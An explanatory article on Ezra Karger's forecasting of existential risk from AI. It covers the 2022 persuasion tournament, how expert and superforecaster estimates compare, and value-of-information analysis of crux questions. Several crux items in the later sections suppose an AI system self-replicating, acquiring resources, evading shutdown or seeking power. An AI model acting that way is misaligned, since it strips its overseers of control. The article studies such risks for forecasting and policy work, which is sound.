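# Ezra Karger on using forecasts to guide AI policy

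## Who is Ezra Karger, and why does he want AI risk stated in numbers?

Ezra Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that collects predictions about artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and biological threats from specialists and from forecasters with strong track records. Some AI researchers think advanced AI could kill much or all of humanity, while others think the chance is too small to guide policy. Karger has mostly contributed a method to this debate. He wants participants to state their probabilities for an outcome they have all defined in the same way, and he has spent several years collecting such probabilities so that others can cite or challenge them.

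Karger entered forecasting as a research subject. After graduating from the University of Chicago in 2014, he took a consulting job in Boston and signed up for the Good Judgment Project, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's team in a forecasting contest funded by the US government. In the long interview that is the best source for his views, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he says he was not much good at first and had no real sense of whether 5% and 10% were different. He credits his improvement to practice, regularly following the news, and following baseball, where unlikely things happen often enough to teach a fan about probability. According to his curriculum vitae, he became a superforecaster, Tetlock's term for an unusually accurate participant, in 2015, and was the most accurate forecaster in two later competitions,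 in 2018 and 2024.

Karger's day job is at the Chicago Fed, which he joined in 2019. He finished a doctorate in economics in 2021, and the Chicago Fed's 2025 *Our People* list gives his title as senior economist. He studies how government policies affect children and households, and helps produce an index of retail sales. In 2022 he co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which he runs with Tetlock and Josh Rosenberg. According to the institute's *About FRI*, it aims to improve decisions on high-stakes issues through expert panels, new forecasting methods and forecasts of what particular policies would do. This work is separate from his job at the Fed, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) states that the views in it do not necessarily reflect those of the bank or the Federal Reserve System.

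### Forecasts that someone can score

Tetlock's research began with a puzzle about experts. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed highly respected analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would come next. With experts so divided, it was unclear what the word "expert" meant. In Tetlock's tournaments, participants put probabilities on events and the organisers kept score, which made the question testable.

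A single probability is almost impossible to refute. An event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five, so a forecaster who said 80% may have been right even if nothing happened. A long run of forecasts can be tested. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events to which they gave a 70% chance happened. But forecasts can be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, anyone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide whether to carry an umbrella.

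Tournaments therefore use scoring rules that also reward distinguishing wet days from dry ones. A common choice, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who believes 80% and says so can expect an average score of 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% or hedging to 60% raises that expected average to 0.20. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

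The superforecasters are the people who came out of this process with the best scores. They earned the title on questions that resolved within a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, or whether protests would break out in a country. Karger thinks there is good evidence that their accuracy lasts, but that evidence comes from short-run questions like these, and nobody has a comparable record on the year 2100. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions, so superforecasters are no longer clearly the best available even on those.

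### The argument for a reference forecast

Karger begins by observing that debates over AI policy already rely on unstated forecasts. His examples are congressional hearings on AI and workshops on AI and biological risk, where speakers assume that the risk is large enough to matter. A legislator who votes for or against making companies test their models for dangerous abilities has judged, at least roughly, whether the harm avoided is worth the cost of the testing. Yet Karger says it is very hard to find people who state the belief they are starting from.

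Words describe risk less precisely than numbers do. Luisa Rodriguez, interviewing Karger, pointed out that a "high" risk from AI might mean 2%, which is high given the stakes, or 40%, or 80%. Karger tells a story about Lina Khan, who said on a New York Times podcast, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction. The interviewer asked whether she therefore put the chance at zero, and she said no, maybe 15%. Karger uses the story to show that very smart people can be miscalibrated about rare events, but it also shows that someone can call herself an optimist and still put the chance of extinction at 15%.

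A numerical forecast is no clearer than a verbal one unless the event it refers to is defined. Karger and his colleagues found that definitions in earlier writing on AI risk ranged from people being annoyed by AI, to AI having some bad effect, to AI causing human extinction. Two people who both say 5% but use different definitions are not agreeing with each other. So the team spent about six months on definitions, and forecasters read about three pages on what counted as an existential catastrophe caused by AI before they gave a figure.

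A definition and a published figure make it easier for a newcomer to the debate to say "I am much less concerned than these people", or much more, and then explain what they missed. Karger calls such figures reference forecasts. They can serve this purpose even if they are wrong, as long as they are public and readers know what event each one describes and whose belief it is.

Before 2022, the closest thing to a reference was a table in *The Precipice*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the coming century at one in ten. (Existential catastrophe includes extinction as well as outcomes that people survive but from which civilisation never recovers.) Many people cited the table, and Karger thought it was a useful survey, but its numbers were the guesses of one person who was not a specialist in most of the risks it covered.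 The only other sources Karger found were a handful of think-tank estimates and a survey that people at a conference had filled in quickly.

Researchers use the newer figures as he hoped. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, used them to ask whether faster science is worth the dangers it brings. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth, includes a scenario at the superforecasters' 0.38%. These examples are from academic work, and they don't yet show that having the numbers improves debate in a legislature.

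Another fair objection is that the starting number may not matter much. Two people can differ tenfold on the risk and still want the same law, in which case asking for their probabilities highlights a disagreement that doesn't affect the decision. Karger partly accepts this. He has asked whether his own work focuses on the wrong thing, and whether people who are far apart on the probability would readily agree on, say, a liability regime for AI companies. But nobody can tell whether a policy choice depends on the probability until someone has tested it with actual numbers.

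### The comparison with inflation

Karger is an economist, and his favourite precedent is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked economists since the 1960s what they expect for inflation, growth and unemployment. Central banks follow the answers closely. He argues that if governments are going to keep discussing existential risk, they should have a similar record of how beliefs change over time about the danger and about which policies would help.

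The comparison with the economic survey holds for tracking opinion but not for checking accuracy. A regular survey with fixed wording shows whether opinion is moving, whatever the subject. But economists also learn how far to trust such surveys because inflation figures come out every month, so everyone can see within the year if a forecaster was too gloomy about prices. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way. Suppose one group says 3% and another says 0.38%, and humanity is still here in 2100. Their Brier penalties would be 0.0009 and about 0.00001, both so close to zero that the result would barely favour either group. If humanity had died out, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

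Karger and colleagues wrote about this problem in a 2022 paper, before the figures existed. They open by conceding that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned" with existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find. The questions that plainly matter may take decades to resolve, and those that resolve soon can be scored strictly but may have little to do with the long-run danger. They also admit that bare probabilities "win few hearts and minds", since people want explanations. They still think the exercise is worthwhile when the stakes are this large, even if forecasters can see only one to five years ahead.

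### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was an attempt to produce the missing reference. Karger and Tetlock applied for funding in the summer of 2021, prompted by Ord's book and by the COVID-19 pandemic, which some people later claimed to have predicted. The Musk Foundation gave $1.5 million. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with FRI, says 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts.

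It had four stages. Each person first gave forecasts privately. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams and revised their numbers. Next the organisers merged the two kinds of team and asked for another revision. Finally each team looked at what other teams had said and could update once more. Participants wrote down the reasons for their numbers at every stage. Everyone answered the core questions about extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on topics such as spending on the largest AI training runs.

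For the short-run questions, the organisers set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, under a proper scoring rule. A ten-dollar bonus in 2100 would not make anyone work harder, so on the long-run questions they also asked each participant to predict the superforecasters' and experts' answers, and rewarded those who came close. Karger and his co-authors call this method reciprocal scoring. In an earlier experiment, they split 1,500 members of the public into three groups and gave them questions that would soon resolve. One group earned money for predicting superforecasters' answers, another earned it for predicting the truth, and the third had no such incentive. The first two groups did about equally well, and both did better than the third. This gives the method some support, but only for short-run questions. The XPT's headline figures are participants' own, unrewarded forecasts.

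Those figures, all medians, were as follows. "Catastrophe" means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% (AI experts) | 2% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% (all experts) | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% (all experts) | 9% |

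Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for only some risks. For extinction from natural causes such as asteroid impacts, where there is a long physical record to reason from, experts put the chance at 0.004% and superforecasters gave almost exactly the same figure. The groups disagreed about dangers without such a record, most of all about AI. Months of argument did little to close the gap, which *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) calls the study's most puzzling scientific result.

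The sample is the weakest part of the design for Karger's purpose. A reference forecast is useful because readers know whose opinion it is, but the AI experts in this one were those who chose to apply. The team wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks, asked its contacts to pass the invitation on, and sorted through about 500 applications. Karger calls the result a convenience sample and does not claim that it represents experts in general. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers raised that figure in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), along with the dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The bias may not all run in one direction. Karger suspects that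 some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to spend fifty hours forecasting them, and three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the risks were not real. He says that if he ran the study again, he would draw the experts from a defined list.

The forecasts also date from 2022, and the tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI progress on the benchmark questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The 3% figure is therefore a poor guide to what AI experts think in 2026. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus had a mean estimate of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. But Metaculus asked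 different people a different question, so comparing its estimate with the XPT's cannot show whether anyone has changed their mind. That would require putting the same questions repeatedly to a stable group, which Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) have since begun doing with AI experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

Karger told Rodriguez that forecasting is one approach among several to a hard problem, not "the be-all and end-all". He says researchers do not yet know how to ask people for very small probabilities, so every figure in the table could be too high or too low. The experts and the superforecasters "might both be wrong" in the same direction, which is one reason he resists the idea that the truth must lie between 0.38% and 3%.

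## What can a policymaker do with probabilities that differ so widely?

AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. An official who reads both figures will probably want to know which group to believe. In the 2024 interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Luisa Rodriguez asked Karger which group deserved more weight. She said she would have expected to side with the superforecasters, but some of their figures were lower than her own and she found herself drifting towards the experts, which made her suspicious of her reasoning. Karger wouldn't pick a group, and he also argued against using a weighted average as a compromise.

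### The case against splitting the difference

Karger sees reasons to trust either group. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, though only on short-run questions. Experts may know better if AI is changing so quickly that only people close to the research can follow it, because a record from ordinary times would then be weaker evidence of accuracy.

He also has doubts about both groups, starting with who chose to take part. Any worried experts who were too busy to join would probably have raised the experts' figure, and the superforecasters who declined because they saw no real risk would have lowered theirs. The gap between the groups may therefore be somewhat wider than it was in the tournament. Karger worries less about the missing experts, because the figures he got resemble those in earlier expert surveys.

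A more serious problem is that the two groups might share an error. Researchers know very little about how well anyone forecasts rare events, because the events happen too rarely for anyone to learn whether 1% or one in a million was closer. If people generally overstate tiny probabilities, 3% and 0.38% are both too high, and so is every weighted average of them.

Averages have a good record elsewhere. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-run questions in 2025, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. Combining forecasts works because individual errors partly cancel out, but it doesn't remove an error that everyone shares.

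An average can also describe a future that nobody expects. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster AI progress of the previous year would continue or return to the older trend. His forecasts often landed halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so his forecasts were too low.

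Karger told Rodriguez that he has "pretty strongly held beliefs" about these risks, which the tournament hardly changed. It is a little awkward that he gives no number of his own in the interview, since he wants people to state the belief they are starting from.

### Running the decision with both numbers

Karger instead suggests a robustness test, in which the official works through the decision once with the experts' probability and once with the superforecasters', and checks whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the official doesn't need to settle which group is right. If it changes, Karger thinks the official should be less confident about the decision.

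Suppose a policy would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth, and the government values preventing extinction at 1,000 units. If the risk is 3%, the policy lowers it by 0.3 percentage points, which is worth 3 units. If the risk is 0.38%, the policy is worth 0.38 units. If the government uses the average of the two risks, 1.69%, the policy is worth 1.69 units. The table gives the policy's value minus its cost, for three possible costs.

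| Cost | Net value at 3% | Net value at 0.38% | Net value at 1.69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +2.8 | +0.18 | +1.49 |
| 1 | +2 | −0.62 | +0.69 |
| 5 | −2 | −4.62 | −3.31 |

The policy passes on both groups' figures at a cost of 0.2 and fails on both at a cost of 5. At a cost of 1, the result depends on which group you believe. Someone who saw only the last column would approve the policy without learning that it costs more than two and a half times what it is worth if the superforecasters are right.

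Rodriguez asked whether to compare forecasts by their ratio or by the difference in percentage points. Karger says it depends on what the forecast is for. In the same example, the policy removes a fixed share of the risk, so the eightfold gap between the groups' forecasts makes the policy worth eight times as much to one group as to the other, and they would disagree about any cost between 0.38 and 3 units. If the groups had said 50% and 60%, they would have been further apart in percentage points, but the policy would be worth 50 or 60 units, and they would disagree only about costs in that narrow range.

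Percentage points matter more when the goal is an absolute level of risk. Karger imagines a government that wants to keep the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 under 5%. It has already met that goal if the superforecasters' estimate of 2% is right, but it would have to cut the risk by more than half if the experts' estimate of 12% is right. Points also matter when a policy removes a fixed amount of risk. If everyone agrees that a particular danger adds 0.1 points, eliminating it is worth the same to both groups, even if they disagree about the other risks.

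The choice of measure even affects whether the tournament's debates seem to have brought the two groups closer together. AI experts began at 6% and ended at 3%, while superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between them shrank by more than half, from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to about 8. Karger thinks someone who cares only about ratios would see little convergence.

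### When the answer changes and someone still has to choose

Karger's real example is a study by Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, of whether faster science is worth the dangers it brings. The danger here is engineered pandemics rather than AI. Clancy found that the benefits of science outweigh the harms as long as the new dangers kill fewer than about 0.15% of people a year and don't threaten civilisation. He derived a rate of 0.0021% from the superforecasters' answers and 0.0385% from the experts'. Both are well under the limit, so this part of his conclusion passes Karger's test.

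The conclusion changes once extinction is included. Clancy derived an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 625,000 from the superforecasters and 1 in 4,375 from the experts, roughly a 140-fold gap. He then calculated how valuable humanity's long-run future would have to be for a one-year pause in science to be the better choice. He measured that value in years of wellbeing for everyone alive today. In his more realistic model, the threshold was 95 years using the experts' figures and about 19,000 using the superforecasters'. Many people would value the future between those two thresholds, so for them the decision depends on which forecasts are right.

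Clancy eventually gave the superforecasters about a 3 in 4 chance of being right, partly because participants with lower risk estimates were better at predicting what other participants would say. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for AI, where the people most convinced of the danger overestimated how worried others were. This is weak evidence about the danger, since someone can misjudge their colleagues and still be right about AI. Clancy also cites a 2014 study in which specialists estimated the chances of biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their ranges add up to 2.75 expected attacks and the low ends to 1.23. Apparently one attack took place.

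Clancy put the chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk at about 6%, after allowing for other ways it might turn out harmless or even protective. He would not multiply that chance by a value for the whole future, because he distrusts models that reach so far beyond experience. He recommends promoting science and reducing its risks as separate goals.

The robustness test identifies the decisions that depend on whom you believe, but it can't settle them. For those decisions, it may help to work out how much weight on the experts would change the answer. In the invented example, the policy that costs 1 unit is worth adopting if you give the experts more than about 24% of the weight. Under Clancy's weights, which he chose for a different risk, the policy would be worth 1.035 units, barely more than it costs. A committee might agree on whether the experts deserve more than a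 quarter of the weight even if it could never agree on an exact figure.

The test has another weakness, which follows from Karger's argument against averaging. If the true risk may lie outside the range, a policy that passes at both 0.38% and 3% may still be a mistake. The 0.2-unit policy breaks even at a risk of 0.2%, so it isn't worth the money if the real risk is 0.05%. Officials would do better to ask for the break-even risk as well, and to consider how sure they are that the real risk is above it.

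### Small probabilities depend on how you ask

One of Karger's experiments gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. His team asked several hundred members of the public, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific, the same questions about existential risk. Their median was 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures were between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers. The researchers then went back to the same people and showed them eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities. The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

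If the probability were 1 in 30 million, the policy in the invented example would be worth about three millionths of a unit, so even the cheapest version would cost more than it was worth.

People who see a list of tiny numbers may answer with a tiny number because of the list, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Karger's team tested this by removing the lowest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger says they may have had little sense of what such numbers mean, or may have meant that the risk was as low as the list allowed, and he isn't sure how to tell. Either way, the 1 in 30 million is a poor estimate of the risk. But the original 2% also looks much less reliable, and it was close to the answers of the experts and superforecasters, who as of 2024 had not done the same exercise.

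Rodriguez asked Karger whether this made him pessimistic about the whole project. He said it made him excited, because people already rely on low-probability forecasts all the time and researchers can study how to ask for them, starting with events whose frequency they know. He asked her for the chance that an American would die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she revised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

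A single guess is weak evidence, and extinction from AI, unlike lightning deaths, has no base rate. Karger proposes moving gradually toward questions without one, for instance by asking about lightning deaths fifty years from now, when technology may have changed the odds. In 2024, early results from an experiment led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers, but these results came from only a few hundred people. Until researchers know more, Karger advises treating the method of asking as another source of uncertainty and widening the range of figures in any model that uses these forecasts.

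### Is a probability the right thing to ask for?

Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that wording is only part of the problem. Writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, he separates randomness from ignorance. If you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3, since a third of the sides you've seen have one. But you know only that at least one of the six sides has a star and that as many as four could. Lohn calls the 1/6 the Belief in a star and the 4/6 its Plausibility, and the difference between them measures your ignorance.

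He suggests that experts on AI risk give three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. A single probability can conceal very different answers. In a later FRI study, a group of people worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25%. That could mean 0.25 certainty that it will happen, 0.75 that it won't, and no ignorance. It could also mean 0.001 certainty that it will happen, 0.003 that it won't, and 0.996 ignorance, because 0.001 is a quarter of the total certainty of 0.004. An official should treat those two answers differently.

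Karger's test detects uncertainty only when the groups disagree. If experts and superforecasters had both said 3% while knowing almost nothing, every decision would have passed or failed the test with no sign that the estimate was unreliable.

But Lohn's numbers don't settle many decisions either. On the second set of answers, Belief in a catastrophe is 0.001 and its Plausibility is 0.997. If an official uses these as the lowest and highest possible risk (which Lohn warns isn't always legitimate), the invented policy is worth between 0.1 and 99.7 units, a range that includes all three costs in the table. To choose, the official needs either a rule about how cautious to be or a best guess within the range, and that best guess is itself a probability. Lohn's two extra questions, about the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe, seem most useful for deciding whether to pay for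 more evidence before acting.

### Who has been more accurate about AI?

A policymaker would have reason to give one group more weight if it had clearly forecast better so far. In 2024 Karger expected the results to be "muddled", with superforecasters ahead on some questions and experts on others, possibly including AI. He was largely right. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend.

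The experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did, though not well. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on four benchmarks, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

The experts' more accurate forecasts about AI may not mean that they understood it better, because they were less accurate than superforecasters on two climate questions. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts were also further off on the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, and progress in AI happened to be fast.

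Other evidence does suggest that superforecasters have particular trouble forecasting AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a test that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress by more than anyone else. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept guessing too low. In his October 2026 review, Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

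Expert forecasts have also been badly wrong. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd says that OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026, and that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd's review covers examples he selected himself, including his own forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a milder picture. The median forecast in its survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against an actual 40.7%), and its one large miss was a 20-point underestimate on a cybersecurity benchmark. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" but notes that some experts see no problem to explain. The misses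 are also closer to one mistake than to a dozen, because anyone who expected the faster trend to fade would have been too low on many benchmarks at once.

All of this is about how fast AI improves. A forecast of extinction also depends on whether people can control advanced systems and how governments respond, and a forecaster who misjudged the speed of progress could still be right about those. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on growth or employment by now, and so far they have been right, even as AI overtook their benchmark forecasts. If AI is moving faster than expected, dangerous systems could arrive sooner and have more of the century in which to do harm. That gives a superforecaster some reason to raise a 0.38% estimate, but the benchmark results aren't enough to work out by how much.

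The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk. With only 38 questions and small differences in accuracy, the check could easily have missed a modest relationship. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about AI risk for decades, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would be strong evidence for the experts' view of how fast AI is advancing, but much weaker evidence for their 3% estimate of long-run risk.

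## Can near-term indicators settle the disagreement over AI risk?

Nobody can wait until 2100 to find out whether the experts or the superforecasters were right about AI. The two groups could argue until one persuades the other, or they could agree on events in the next few years that would change their minds, and watch for those. Karger and his colleagues have tried both approaches, and both achieved less than he had hoped.

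The 2022 tournament was the first test of persuasion. Participants voted on which teammates had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the organisers paid the winners cash prizes. Over four months the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk halved and the superforecasters' fell by about a quarter, but the two groups remained far apart. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger calls persuasion "largely a wash". The narrowing is statistically significant only if you treat the forecasts as independent, and he doesn't put much weight on it. The experts may have become less worried because AI safety was getting more attention in the news, and many of them dropped out during the tournament.

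Karger read the debates as they happened, and their quality varied a lot. In some, an expert would cite Toby Ord's book and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. In better ones, someone changed their forecast after another participant pointed out a fact they had missed. Nobody moderated these discussions or made opponents talk face to face, so it was reasonable to think a better-run debate would do more.

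### A longer argument between fewer people

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that debate in April and May 2023. Karger worked on it but gives most of the credit to Josh Rosenberg. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. They recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament) and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement suggested people who could argue the concerned side well.

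Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted as existential if it caused extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. For eight weeks, participants read, argued on an online forum and held regular video calls with someone from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

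The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

The team considered four explanations for why the disagreement persisted. The two sides might misunderstand each other, expect different things by 2030, expect different things in the longer run, or disagree about how the world works in ways that go beyond AI.

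Misunderstanding seems the least likely explanation for the disagreement. When the researchers asked participants for the best arguments on each side, their summaries of their opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents had written. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position omitted the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Three concerned participants also said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group. Still, Karger rejects this explanation. He says critics can always ask for more hours of discussion, but he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement.

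### How much would early evidence change anyone's mind?

Karger was saddest to give up the idea that the two sides disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. If that were true, events would soon show who was right. To test it, participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, near-term events that might change someone's estimate of the long-run risk. They turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions. For each, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the long-run risk if it did.

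One question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests models for dangerous abilities. The median sceptic thought such a conclusion about 1% likely, and said it would raise their estimate of the long-run risk from 0.1% to about 1%.

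A tenfold increase sounds like a good crux. But imagine a sceptic who gives exactly those three answers. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, because anyone who expects to end up more worried on average should be more worried already. If x is the sceptic's estimate after a "no", then:

0.1% = (1% × 1%) + (99% × x), so x is about 0.091%.

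A "yes" would raise the sceptic's estimate by 0.9 percentage points, and a "no" would lower it by about 0.009. Weighted by the chance of each answer, the average size of the change is about 0.018 points. The sceptic would be far more alarmed if evaluators found these abilities, but expects to have almost the same estimate in 2030 as today.

This is a simplified illustration. The researchers' own measure, value of information (VOI), uses logarithms, so that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than a move from 15% to 18%. With C for the crux and U for the catastrophe, it is:

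VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

Here D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), a standard measure of how far a new probability q is from an old probability p. The researchers divide the result by the maximum VOI, which comes from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The imaginary sceptic's crux scores about 1.8% of that maximum, compared with a median of 0.9% among the real sceptics.

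The table shows the highest-ranked cruxes for each group. All figures are medians, and the last column gives VOI as a share of the maximum.

| Event by 2030 | Chance | Risk estimate if it happens | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concerned group** | | | |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 2.43% |
| Major powers officially at war with each other for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2.04% |
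| Evaluators find the dangerous abilities described above | 25% | 25% | 1.35% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 1.51% |
| **Sceptics** | | | |
| Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 5% | 1% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction is over 90% likely by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.45% |
| AI autonomously changes or heavily influences a democratic election | 0.3% | 1% | 0.03% |
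| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

(Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.)

Each group would learn most from finding that people like themselves had changed their minds. Karger calls questions about such changes "trick cruxes", and he takes their high ranking as a sign that participants answered sensibly. If people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something that would persuade you too, so participants probably weren't just promising to follow the crowd. But the two groups had little of this trust in each other, and the median sceptic's view would not change at all if the alignment researchers became less worried.

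Some popular topics turned out to be useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate if US economic growth averaged 4% a year, if the government required testing of AI systems before release, or if AI became a partisan issue.

### What would bring the two sides closer?

A crux can be informative to one person without reducing a disagreement. The researchers therefore also calculated the value of discrimination (VOD), which is the current disagreement between two people minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer. They did this for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The evaluator question came out best, and the pair with the median result, under the aliases Blake and Yael, gave these estimates:

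| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought a "yes" was 15% likely and Yael 31.5%. The researchers combined these into a chance of about 22% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. They calculated that learning the answer would remove 5.35% of the pair's disagreement, or about 1.2 of the 22.7 points. That percentage is based on a logarithmic measure of disagreement. Averaging the last two gaps in the table, weighted by how likely each one is, gives a reduction closer to one point.

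Resolving one of the best cruxes that 22 people could find in eight weeks would still leave about 95% of the expected gap in place. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. The expected narrowing comes from the more likely case, in which years pass without such a finding and Yael becomes slightly less worried.

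Some evidence would push the groups apart. Both sides expect that the alignment researchers won't halve their estimates. If they don't, concerned participants would become somewhat more worried, while most sceptics would ignore the result. For the median pair, this question would increase disagreement by about a tenth.

Some of this follows from the starting numbers. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, whatever evidence is coming. So the sceptics could not have predicted that they would probably end up near the concerned group. They could still be wrong, in which case the evidence would move them much further than they expect.

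### Is the dispute about when AI becomes dangerous?

The groups agreed about the distant future more than Karger expected. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years: extinction, the loss of half the population, and average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

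| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

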